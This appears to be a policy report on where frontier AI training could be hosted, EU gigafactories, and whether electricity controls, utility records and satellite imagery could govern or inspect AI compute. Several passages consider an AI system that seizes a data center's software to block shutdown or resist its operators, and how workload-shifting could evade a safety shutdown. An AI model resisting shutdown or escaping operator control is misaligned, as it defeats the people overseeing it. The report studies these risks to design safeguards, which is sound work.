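Spreading data centers across one small country does not protect them from a war that reaches all of it. In Bahrain, AWS lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline, and most customers recovered by moving their work to other regions. Atalan suggests that Gulf states back up one another's data centers and also keep capacity in countries such as India, Singapore and the United States. The distant backups would be safer, since Iran attacked several Gulf states in the same weeks, but Gulf governments would find them harder to accept because they built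 at home partly to keep their data there.

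## Which other countries could host frontier training?

Malaysia already has a data center large enough for a frontier training run, and companies are building others in Norway, Finland and Portugal. But none of these countries has a developer at the frontier, and foreign companies will probably own or use most of the chips.

### Hosting, owning and training

A country that hosts a data center on its territory can tax the operator, inspect the buildings and apply its own laws, but the owner of the chips decides who may use them. Training a frontier model also requires a developer with researchers, data and a great deal of money, and that developer can work from another continent.

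The data center at Narvik, in northern Norway, may have its host, chip owner and chip user in three different countries. Norway supplies the land and hydropower. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, the British company Nscale probably owns the chips and Microsoft will probably use them. If Microsoft trained a frontier model there, Norway would have hosted the training without gaining a frontier model of its own.

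### What a developer looks for

A run the size of Grok 4's needs about 145,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, which draw roughly 150 MW. Matching the largest US sites due in 2028 would take about 2 GW of power. The host country also needs permission to import the chips, billions of dollars in capital and a customer for the computing.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same 100 MW data center in ten countries. Chips, the largest expense, cost about the same everywhere, so the differences between countries came mostly from how soon a site could get power. They estimate that getting from project approval to the first running chips takes 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE and the United States offer the best returns, followed by Finland, Canada and India. A long war in the Gulf would push the UAE to sixth.

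The estimates for countries outside the United States are rough. The 39-month estimate for a grid-powered site in India, for example, is based mainly on two projects by one company, Colt. According to the paper, 100 MW is also no longer frontier-training scale, so the ranking is better evidence of where companies can build data centers for inference than of which countries could host the largest training runs.

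### The European Union

Europe had about 14.8 GW of data center power in 2025 (Euronews, 2026), nearly a third of the roughly 50 GW that the property firm Savills counts in the United States (ITPro, *Data center markets are booming in these EMEA countries*). Little of Europe's capacity is for AI, though, and the EU has less than 5% of the world's AI compute. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appeared to have less compute than Amazon's New Carlisle site.

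The EU plans up to seven "AI gigafactories". The *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), issued by the EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, requires each to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful existing AI factories. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the size of each at around 100,000 chips. At Abilene, 100,000 chips used a little over 200 MW, about a sixth of the power Colossus 2 has now.

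*EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own* (Shelton, 2026) reports that the EU hopes to raise more than €30 billion ($34 billion) for seven gigafactories. At Abilene's cost per megawatt, that would pay for about 900 MW of IT power, so all seven together would be smaller than Colossus 2 is today.

Much of the money is also uncertain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU will promise to buy computing time instead of paying for construction. It will commit up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match that. If they exactly match the full 17%, public buyers will cover about a third of the cost, and the owners must find other customers for the rest. The EU has committed €1 billion so far, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

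The timetable has slipped several times. Bids were originally due on 12 November. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that nobody had bid and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline was not alarming, since bidders often wait until the end. The deadline for the projects with smaller subsidies then moved to 4 February 2027, because governments needed time to approve their contributions. Bidders for the larger subsidies, of up to €1 billion per site, have until 30 December to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The Commission plans to choose the winners early in 2027.

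The sites should be running by mid-2028, according to Stan (2026), *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*, on the Romanian news site HotNews. Abilene's first building took about 16 months, so the target is possible for a site that already has power, but few sites do. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Power and place* found that access to power was the greatest constraint in all seven European countries it surveyed, including Germany, France and Spain. Some developers have reportedly turned to Belgium because Germany's grid is so congested.

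Faster grid connections are possible in some places. The French utility EDF is offering plots that already have a grid connection, totaling up to 2 GW, according to paczyzak's *Data center incentive schemes*. A DNV study cited by Engel suggests that congested parts of the Dutch grid could take 5 to 15% more load if data centers accepted occasional interruptions.

Private projects may overtake the gigafactories. Start Campus is building a 1.2 GW data center hub at Sines, Portugal, and a project near Lille, France, will have 240 MW, according to Euronews. Sines could host a very large training run if most of the hub went to one AI developer, but its announced size gives little indication of how much one developer will get.

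### The United Kingdom

A grid connection takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere in Britain, so a developer that applied today could wait until the end of 2031 or later. The 34-month estimate for a typical British project is shorter because it includes sites that generate their own power.

The government has responded with AI Growth Zones, which offer cheaper electricity, faster planning decisions and grid connections up to five years sooner. If a zone saved the full five years, a site expecting power in 2035 would get it in 2030, two years after the largest US sites now under construction should be finished.

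The best-known British project is much smaller than those. Nscale (2025) bought a site at Loughton, northeast of London, with 50 MW of capacity, expandable to 90 MW, according to Digitalisation World's *AI hyperscaler, Nscale, to invest $2.5 billion in the UK*. Data Center Map's undated directory entry, *Nscale Loughton*, lists the site as planned. With 50 MW and today's chips, the site could complete a typical frontier run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, but a run like Grok 4's would take most of a year.

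Britain has people who can train frontier models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google owns the company and has its largest AI campuses in the American Midwest. A government that wanted a British frontier model would need a domestic developer and far more compute.

### The Nordic countries and Canada

The Nordic countries offer cheap, low-carbon power and cold air, which reduces cooling costs. Epoch AI reports electricity prices of 4 to 5 cents per unit for Narvik, compared with up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe. If the unit is a kilowatt-hour, a 5-cent difference would save a 1 GW site about $0.44 billion a year, or roughly 8% of its combined capital and electricity costs.

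Finland has attracted the most money. Google, Microsoft and TikTok have committed more than $30.2 billion there (Hong, 2026, *Meet the data center capital of Europe*). The cloud company Nebius is building a 310 MW site at Lappeenranta that will open in phases from 2027. Nebius is based in Amsterdam, but it had recently won more than $40 billion of supply contracts with US technology companies (Kauranen and Sterling, 2026, *Nebius furthers European expansion with $10 billion AI data centre in Finland*), so American developers may use much of its capacity. Lappeenranta is also near the Russian border, which is a greater concern after the strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

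Nebius's older Finnish site, at Mäntsälä, has up to 75 MW, according to Capacity (2026). In Norway, nothing was running at Narvik in July, but Epoch AI expected 92 MW of IT power there by the end of 2026. Because the chips will be new and efficient, that would provide about 265,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. A site of that size could do the computing for nine typical frontier training runs in 100 days. A project at Strängnäs, Sweden, could be larger than any of these, at 350 to 750 MW, according to Euronews.

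Even Finland has a queue for grid connections. Its grid has received about 24 GW of requests, while its data centers now use about 285 MW and may use 1.5 GW by 2030, according to Converge Digest's *Nebius, Microsoft and TikTok drive Finland’s AI data center surge*. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop two-thirds of requests when they have to pay. That would still leave 8 GW, about five times the use projected for 2030.

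Canada has large hydroelectric resources and a similar climate, and it ranks just behind Finland in the Carnegie model. But the model forecasts how a typical project would fare, so the ranking doesn't show that anyone is building a frontier-sized site there.

### Malaysia, India and South Korea

Malaysia has moved fastest. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that a site in Johor, across the water from Singapore, reached 473 MW of IT power and 584,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026. That is about three-quarters of Fairwater Atlanta's compute, and enough for a 100-day training run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twenty times a typical frontier run. Workers began clearing the land in June 2023, and the first 50 MW was running by the end of 2024.

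Epoch AI inferred nearly half of the 473 MW from images taken in the spring, when the last four buildings looked mostly complete. It allowed six months for workers to finish them and for the operator to reach full capacity. A similar method overestimated Abilene's capacity at first, so Nusajaya may have less than 473 MW running.

Nobody outside the companies involved seems to know who owns the chips. DayOne, the Singaporean company that runs the site, has secured more than 1 GW of renewable power in Malaysia, according to Converge Digest's *Singapore’s DayOne accelerates growth with US$4.5 billion raise*. Malaysia has tightened its approvals of sites and power, according to Blackridge Research's *Empyrion Wins Approval for Hyperscale Data Center in Johor*. The US rule of November will make future chips harder to get, but it exempts US-based companies, so American cloud companies can expand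 in Malaysia more easily than anyone else. Oracle already owns a 72 MW site in neighbouring Indonesia, according to Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam*.

India generates far more electricity than Malaysia but builds data centers more slowly. Colt took six years to open a 100 MW data center in Mumbai after buying the land. The government now offers a twenty-year tax holiday to foreign operators that serve global customers. The holiday could be worth over half a billion dollars to a 100 MW site, about what the developer would gain by opening a year sooner, but it costs the state much more than quicker approvals would. Amazon nevertheless added $13 billion to its Indian plans in June, according to *Weekly Data Centre News* (datacentrenews, 2026), which also reported talks about two 1.2 GW sites in South Korea. More than half of South Korea's recent grid upgrades have run late, and one major transmission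 line is eight years behind schedule.

The table gives the largest known AI site running or under construction for each country, except the British site, which is only planned. Lists of sites outside the United States are incomplete, so larger ones may exist. The figures for Nusajaya exclude cooling, while company announcements may include it.

| Case | Largest site | Hosts frontier-scale compute? | Owns the compute? | Can train a frontier model? |
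|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU outside the Nordic countries | Sines, 1,200 MW, under construction | Probably by 2030 | Partly, if the gigafactories open | Not yet |
| United Kingdom | Loughton, 50 MW, planned | No | Partly, through Nscale | Only through Google's subsidiary |
| Nordic countries | Lappeenranta, 310 MW, under construction (the Strängnäs project could reach 350 to 750 MW) | Probably from 2027 | Mostly foreign companies | No |
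| Malaysia | Nusajaya, 473 MW, running | Yes | Unknown | No |

### A coalition of allies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that the United States and other democracies build AI infrastructure together. They argue that the United States will face grid limits and growing local opposition, and that relying on the Gulf instead would put too much compute in a dangerous region under autocratic governments. Canada could contribute hydropower, Australia solar power and Europe capital. The United States, its allies and India together generate considerably more electricity than China.

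The coalition would be a loose network without a treaty or central organisation. Each member would speed up its own permits and grid connections, and give priority to projects that brought clean power or paid for grid upgrades. Members would also approve one another's investments faster, agree on testing and transparency rules for AI developers, and invest jointly in scarce inputs such as critical minerals. The most forceful option is for the United States to give members preferential access to its chips.

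Under the proposal, companies and private investors would pay for the data centers. The proposal opposes electricity subsidies because profitable projects don't need them, though it would support help for makers of scarce equipment if the market failed to expand production. It also suggests pooled investment funds and notes that Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. Relying on private funding keeps the cost to taxpayers low, but it leaves the coalition with no money of its own to direct to a country that investors avoid.

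The case for speed depends on the model's assumption that a data center earns the same revenue everywhere. In the paper's check of that assumption, cloud prices were 23% higher in South Korea. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by 8.5%, while a year's delay lowers it by about 5.5%, so higher prices could easily make up for South Korea's slow grid. The price data cover only older chips and inference, but they suggest that customers matter at least as much as permits.

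Europe's shortage of customers for its planned gigafactories may be harder to fix than its grid. The European technology think tank interface argues that the gigafactory plan suits companies that train frontier models, and that Europe has too few such companies to fill the sites. The EU's call therefore allows the big cloud companies to be the main early customers, and Open Future notes that the services they run there may escape the project's sovereignty conditions. A European-owned gigafactory could end up with mostly American users.

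Adding up the allies' electricity has a similar weakness, because a data center in Germany cannot use spare power in Canada and the total includes power that homes and factories already use. As with the Gulf campuses, new sites would add little to total compute while chips are the tighter limit.

The hardest problem is dependence on the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that local ownership doesn't free a host from foreign chips, and that a foreign model running in a local data center soon falls behind without updates from its developer. The EU has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American, to help the gigafactories get hardware. Phillips-Robins and colleagues offer the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule as one model for preferential access, but that rule capped chip imports to Portugal, an EU and NATO member, and the cap would have applied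 to Sines. They suggest negotiating a new version with allies instead of imposing it, but members would still have to trust the next US administration to honor it.

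## Would control over electricity govern AI better than control over chips?

Control over chips is the stronger tool for governing AI, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones while any country can generate electricity. But electricity controls can stop computers that are already running, which today's chip controls can't do. A government can cut the power to a data center on its own territory within minutes, even if the owner bought the chips years ago.

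### What makes compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI because it has four properties:

- Detectability: outsiders can notice when someone uses a large amount of it.
- Excludability: someone can stop a particular user from getting it.
- Quantifiability: people can measure, report and check the amount.
- Supply chain concentration: a few companies control key steps in making it, and nobody can quickly replace them.

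They rate compute high on all four, and data, algorithms and talent high on none. They don't rate electricity, but applying the same definitions to it gives the results below.

| Property | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | High for large sites, but a meter doesn't show what the computers do |
| Excludability | High, though mostly before the sale | Medium, because a site can generate its own power |
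| Quantifiability | High | Medium, because the compute per megawatt-hour varies |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low |

Large AI data centers are hard to hide, in large part because they use so much electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 MW existed in 2023. Chips are easier to hide, at least until someone installs them, which helps smugglers bring restricted ones into China.

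A power meter reveals less about what a site is doing. During a large training run, servers draw on average 70 to 80% of their maximum power for months, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). But climate simulations, drug research and financial modelling can also keep a big cluster busy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish these from AI training, and that no published study measures its false alarm rate. Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

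Chips and electricity differ most in when a supplier can withhold them. A chip seller can refuse an order, but after delivery the buyer decides who uses the chip. Ansari points out that export controls assume governments can check how buyers use chips after the sale and detect chips that pass through third countries, but the controls provide no way to do either. A data center needs electricity continuously, so its supplier can shut it down at any time by cutting the power, unless the site has its own generators.

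Electricity and chips are both easy to measure, but electricity use is a poor measure of compute. Suppose a meter shows that a site's servers drew 100 MW for 100 days. If they were Huawei's CloudMatrix systems running at 40% of top speed, they performed about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. With the newer chips that Epoch AI expects at Meta's Hyperion site in 2028, the total would be about 7.6 × 10^26, four times as much. And if the site spent that time answering users' requests, none of that compute went to training. Counting the chips gives a much better upper limit on compute.

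Chips and electricity differ most in how concentrated their supply is, since no company is as indispensable to electricity as ASML is to advanced chips. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia's share of data center GPUs was over 90%, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite. The United States can therefore restrict most of the world's supply of advanced chips by persuading a handful of companies and the governments of a few allies.

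### Are turbine makers a chokepoint?

Of the equipment used to generate electricity, gas turbines come closest to chips as a chokepoint. Three companies make most of them, and buyers wait years for the largest models. The companies are based in the United States, Germany and Japan, so three allied governments could in principle block sales to a country.

Withholding gas turbines would achieve little because buyers have substitutes. The only substitute for an advanced AI chip is a larger number of weaker ones, but a country without new gas turbines can burn coal, build reactors, install solar panels and batteries, or use the power plants it already has. China, the main target of US chip controls, already has far more power than its chips can use, so withholding turbines would restrict a resource it is not short of.

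A turbine embargo would also be hard to aim at AI. Most turbines serve ordinary utilities, and a government could promise to use a new turbine for a town and then send the town's old supply to a data center. Advanced AI chips have few other uses on that scale, so refusing to sell them does much less harm to hospitals and homes.

Turbine supply matters most to US developers who want to avoid the grid. Washington can regulate these developers without using turbines as a chokepoint, because they build on American land and need American permits and pipelines.

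### What electricity could add

Electricity controls make more sense as an addition to chip controls than as a replacement, because companies evade the two in different ways. They can get around chip controls by smuggling, stockpiling or renting chips abroad, and around electricity controls by generating their own power or moving to another country. A company that evades one control still faces the other. For example, a company that has smuggled in 100,000 chips still needs a place to run them. However, a hostile state with its own chip industry could ignore both controls.

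A government could use the power supply at six points in the life of a data center.

| Control | What the government would do | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Require the developer to state the site's owners, main customers and purpose before it connects | Québec's rules for cryptocurrency mining |
| Verification | Require an independent body to check those statements | Electrical safety inspections before a utility turns on the power |
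| Conditional access | Give power, or more power, only to sites that meet set terms | Ireland and Singapore |
| Monitoring | Require reports when the site's chips, customers or use change | Yearly energy reports from EU data centers above 500 kilowatts |
| Emergency curtailment | Order a site to cut its use in a crisis | Texas and Kazakhstan |
| Physical shutdown | Require switches that work even if the site's software does not | Shutoff equipment in Texas |

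The ability to cut power matters most if an AI system itself is the danger. A model that had gained control of a data center's software might block a shutdown command, but it could not stop a person from opening a breaker. It would have to secure a power supply, or persuade people to keep one running, before it could safely resist its operators, and doing so might delay it or expose its plans. Data centers already have emergency switches for fires and electrical accidents, but backup batteries and generators keep the computers running through a power cut, so an effective shutdown would have to disconnect those too.

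### How governments already use these controls

The precedents below concern grid reliability, cost or climate policy. None concerns AI safety.

Québec sets special terms for supplying electricity to cryptocurrency mining and similar work. Hydro-Québec's *Québec's blockchain industry* explains that a company planning to use at least 50 kilowatts for these purposes must say so and accept the terms before it requests a connection. It must also pay the full connection cost in advance. The utility may cut the company's demand to 5% of its peak in the previous 12 months, on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Anyone who uses power for mining without authorization pays a higher price.

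Hydro-Québec's tariff for cryptocurrency miners would not restrain an AI company. Its *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026) gives the penalty for ignoring a cut as one Canadian dollar for each kilowatt-hour above the 5% limit. That is ruinous for a miner, but an AI company would lose more by switching off than by paying. An H100 chip uses about one kilowatt and rents for over US$15,000 a year, or about US$1.70 per kilowatt-hour. A 1 GW site that obeyed every cut for the full 300 hours would give up about US$490 million in rent, while ignoring the cuts would cost it 285 million Canadian dollars. A tariff for AI would need a much higher penalty or a switch that the utility controls.

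Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, decided in December 2025 that a new data center seeking a grid connection must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the full power it requests. It must also meet at least 80% of its yearly demand from new renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland, with six years to get them running. These criteria apply above 10 megavolt-amperes, roughly 10 MW, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). A site that constantly draws 100 MW would need about 700 gigawatt-hours of new renewable electricity a year, or about 240 MW of wind turbines if they produce a third of their capacity on average. The generation condition protects the grid but would weaken any later attempt to shut a site down, because the data center would have its own power plant.

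Singapore goes further and selects the developers itself. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026) reports that two government agencies received more than 20 proposals and in August provisionally awarded 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia. The four companies promised to run more than half of their capacity on green energy, use liquid cooling and invest in the local economy, and all must build on Jurong Island. The agencies will review the need for another round in 18 to 24 months, and if they hold one, they could add a safety condition under the same procedure. But the four awards total 200 MW, a sixth of the power that Colossus 2 had in late November, and rejected developers can look for sites in nearby Johor.

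The closest precedent for shutting down AI is a 2025 Texas law that lets utilities disconnect new loads of 75 MW or more when a power shortage is severe enough to require blackouts. These loads must have shutoff equipment before they connect, according to Utility Dive.

In July 2026 the state's utility commission went further in a case about a 260 MW AI data center, planned jointly with Google, that would share a wind farm's grid connection. The order, described in White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, requires the site to disconnect from the grid within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without payment, and binds any future owner. The developer objected that such fast shutdowns damage hardware and could lose data. The commission answered that the company had accepted this risk in exchange for a faster connection.

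Texas also shows how disclosure can work. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the connection queue, after some had failed to answer an earlier survey on water and power. Any project that doesn't comply will be refused a connection, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). According to White & Case, developers must report their funding, power sources, water use, plans for consulting residents, and owners. The list does not include what the computers will be used for. Weber (2026), in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*, reports that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, is also checking whether the projects are ready to build. A regulator that already asks who controls a site could add a question about AI training with little extra work.

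A government can cut off electricity to one kind of computer user, as Kazakhstan did to cryptocurrency miners in January 2022. Miners had moved there after China banned mining in May 2021, and Kazakhstan's share of the world's Bitcoin computing doubled within months to 18.1%, according to Fortune (2021). The national grid operator, KEGOC, stopped supplying mining companies from 24 to 31 January, as reported in Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region*. KEGOC's *Regarding the causes of power outages in the southern regions of Kazakhstan* (2022) says the operator acted to protect households and the economy during a shortage. It did not blame miners for the blackout on 25 January, which began with a fault in Uzbekistan.

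### Objections and replies

On-site generation is the most serious weakness of control over electricity. Two of Stargate's planned US sites would generate their own power from gas, so disconnecting them from the grid would not stop them. The Texas site beside the wind farm also has 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines under construction, and the July order applies only to the part of the site behind the wind farm's connection. White & Case warns that the 30-minute rule could push developers towards batteries and off-grid power systems.

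A rule that covered only the grid would mostly encourage companies to leave it, but a government can extend its rules to private power plants. These plants need permits, and large ones need a gas pipeline that a regulator can close. Extending the rules requires new legal powers, though, and xAI's turbines in Southaven ran for months while regulators and courts argued over whether they needed a permit.

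Companies can also move abroad, as the miners did when they left China and, according to Fortune, when some later left Kazakhstan for Russia and the United States. An AI training site is harder to move than a mining operation because it needs liquid cooling, fast networks and a very large power supply, and a new one takes a year or more to build, but the AI work can move much faster. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), by engineers at Emerald AI, Nvidia, Oracle and two power organisations, demonstrates software that shifts AI work between distant clusters when one region's grid is under strain. This makes power cuts less disruptive for companies, but it would also help a company escape a safety shutdown by sending the work to another state or country. An order aimed at one model would therefore have to cover every site that could run it.

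Cutting power could harm people who have nothing to do with AI. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf stopped banking and payments, and some clouds also serve hospitals and emergency services. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Texas law exempts critical industrial and natural gas facilities. That exemption protects them when they are separate electricity customers, but not when their data sits in the same building as an AI cluster. Operators could solve much of this in advance by keeping AI training on separate circuits and listing what each circuit supports. The government could also use those lists to identify which halls are for AI.

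The grid also needs protection, because a sudden drop in demand can raise its voltage dangerously. At the 20 MW a minute that SPP normally allows, a 1 GW site would take 50 minutes to shut down. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* describes software that reduces a cluster's power gradually and selectively. This would be the gentlest method if the operator cooperates, but the least useful if the operator refuses or an AI system controls the software.

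Energy regulators also don't know how to judge whether a model is dangerous. They may not have to for an emergency shutdown, since the Texas commission did not need to know what the computers were doing to require a shutoff switch. Conditions based on AI safety are harder, so it makes sense for an AI authority to certify the site and for the utility to check only for the certificate, much as it relies on an electrical inspector.

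An AI agency would probably need a statute to direct an energy regulator. The Québec government published decrees in early 2026 supporting higher electricity prices for data centers and cryptocurrency miners. In October a judge struck them down, holding that the government may express concerns to the energy regulator but cannot impose an outcome, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026). In the United States, an AI agency might need a statute from each state that hosts large sites as well as one from Congress, because the states regulate retail power.

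The power to disconnect data centers would be easy to abuse. A government could use it against a company that criticised it or competed with one it favoured, and the threat alone might be enough to pressure a company. One letter from the Texas governor held up large data centers across the state, with no approvals until after the November elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. Whatever its merits, the pause shows how much one official can do without a new law. Hackers could also attack a remote switch.

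Controls on compute carry similar risks. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that these controls can infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments. They suggest exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the rules regularly and letting companies challenge decisions in court. They would reserve advance controls for harms, such as catastrophes, that nobody could compensate victims for afterwards. For electricity, this suggests a short list of sites that could be shut down, a written standard of evidence and a time limit on each shutdown. In an emergency, court review would have to come after the shutdown, so a company could recover money more easily than lost computing time.

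Disclosure raises a milder version of the problem, because customer lists and training plans are valuable secrets. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would verify companies' claims and how they would keep the information secure. Utilities have no experience guarding AI companies' secrets, so developers could send the sensitive answers directly to the AI authority instead.

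### Speed and reach

Chip controls can affect a project in another country before a site exists. Within days of the US rule on remote access in November, Moonshot gave up its plan to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, a project no American utility could have stopped. The rule has less force over data centers that already serve Chinese companies. If they break it, they risk losing future chips, but the chips they have will keep working.

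Locks or meters built into chips could let a government limit their use after the sale. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If the work began now, they would be common between 2032 and 2034. Ansari also thinks that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes such a scheme possible, is weakening. The AI Futures Project expects China to make advanced chips in large numbers in the 2030s, so the locks might become common around the time many buyers stop needing American chips.

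An electricity control works on chips of any age and origin, but only within the country that imposes it. Most of the world's advanced AI computing is in the United States, so US controls could affect most frontier training, though not at sites in China. Controls can also start early, because developers request a grid connection years before the first chips arrive. A utility could warn the government about a planned gigawatt site long before anyone trains a model there.

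Controls on electricity and chips both become less effective as AI becomes more efficient. Heim and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train. At the efficiency of xAI's Grok 4 run, that much computation would use about 60 megawatt-hours, as much as a 1 GW site uses in four minutes. A dangerous model trained with that much computation would need few chips and would not show up in any request for a grid connection.

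### Matching the control to the purpose

Of the two, only chip controls can slow another country's AI. They are also better for deciding which companies get the most compute, because a government can count chips but cannot work out FLOP from a power meter.

The grid connection process is a better starting point than chip controls for an early list of large domestic data centers. It already exists, it covers sites regardless of who made their chips, and developers who refuse to answer can lose their power supply. Regulators would still need chip counts to turn the list into an estimate of compute.

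Control over electricity is better than control over chips for stopping a training run or a dangerous model that is already operating, though cutting the power is usually the last resort. A court order to the company would do less damage, and so would cutting the site's network connection if the danger lies in what the model does to the outside world. Cutting the power matters when the company won't obey or has lost control, and it requires a tested switch that covers the backup supply and the private generators.

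Most governments have fewer options than the United States. Norway, Malaysia and Portugal do not make advanced chips and cannot withhold them, so their leverage over a foreign company's data center comes from land, permits and power. If they want a say in how the company uses its chips, they will have to set the terms before they connect the data center to the grid, while the company still needs something from them.

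## What could electricity use tell international inspectors?

International inspectors could use electricity consumption to find most AI data centers above about 10 MW, as long as nobody had tried to hide them. Smaller sites are hard to tell from hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 10 MW site can perform 10^25 FLOP in a month, so detection by power use could support a limit on the largest training runs but not the stricter limits in some treaty proposals. At sites that inspectors already know about, power meters could also help show whether the chips are training a model.

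### Utility records and satellite images

A utility's records show how much power each customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use much less at night than during the day, while an AI data center's power use is high and nearly constant. Inspectors could search the records for customers with that pattern.

Satellite images can show the equipment that a data center's electrical load requires. Epoch AI looks for outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, because warehouses and factories rarely have all three. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers found them by searching images of the county for buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

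The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of a site's size. From seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Its other estimates were between 77% and 118% of the figures available for comparison, although it had tuned its model on some of the same data. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

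Some satellites also record heat directly. SatVu, which sells thermal images, says it can observe activity day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK. Power lines are another clue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, notes that public satellite images already show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as a large data center.

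A government can photograph any country from space without asking permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, routinely uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan its visits, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but a country can keep them out of its airspace. Inspectors can get utility records only if the utility cooperates. A government hiding a data center is unlikely to tell its utilities to help, so inspectors would get the best records from the countries they had least reason to suspect.

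An agreement could require every member to share electricity records. The treaty proposal argues that governments would find this easier than sharing other intelligence, because electricity data are usually less sensitive. The EU's yearly energy reports already cover sites far too small for satellites to detect reliably, but data center owners file these reports themselves, so undeclared sites can be missed.

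### How small a site can inspectors find?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. For each task, they ask how small a site can get before the available methods stop working. They conclude that finding hidden sites would become impractical first. A hidden site could be anywhere, whereas inspectors already know where the chips are at a monitored site, and new chips come from a few factories.

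| Site | H100-equivalents | What satellites could see | Others with a similar steady load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other data centers, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 kW | 100 | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Millions of US businesses |

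A 10 MW AI site stands out because it needs so much cooling for a building of its size. It fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers, which are common on mid-size buildings. A 100 kW site's cooling looks the same as the air conditioning on 43% of US commercial buildings.

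The 10 MW limit rests mainly on one test, in which Joshua Clymer trained software to recognise data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study cannot establish the smallest detectable size and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. However, a high detection rate does not show how many warehouses the software would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country.

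Utility records are less helpful than images at 10 MW because they show the load but not its cause. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW (70% confidence) and that only a small fraction housed large AI clusters. The estimate dates from July 2023, covers China poorly and probably missed many sites that companies run for themselves. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Chip factories, chemical plants and university campuses also draw steady power.

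Inspectors could still work through a few thousand candidates, especially if images let them rule out smelters and paper mills. With a 1 MW threshold, the list would be much longer. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 100 kW, so the number above 1 MW must be between about 1,325 and 30,000, not counting hospitals or supermarkets.

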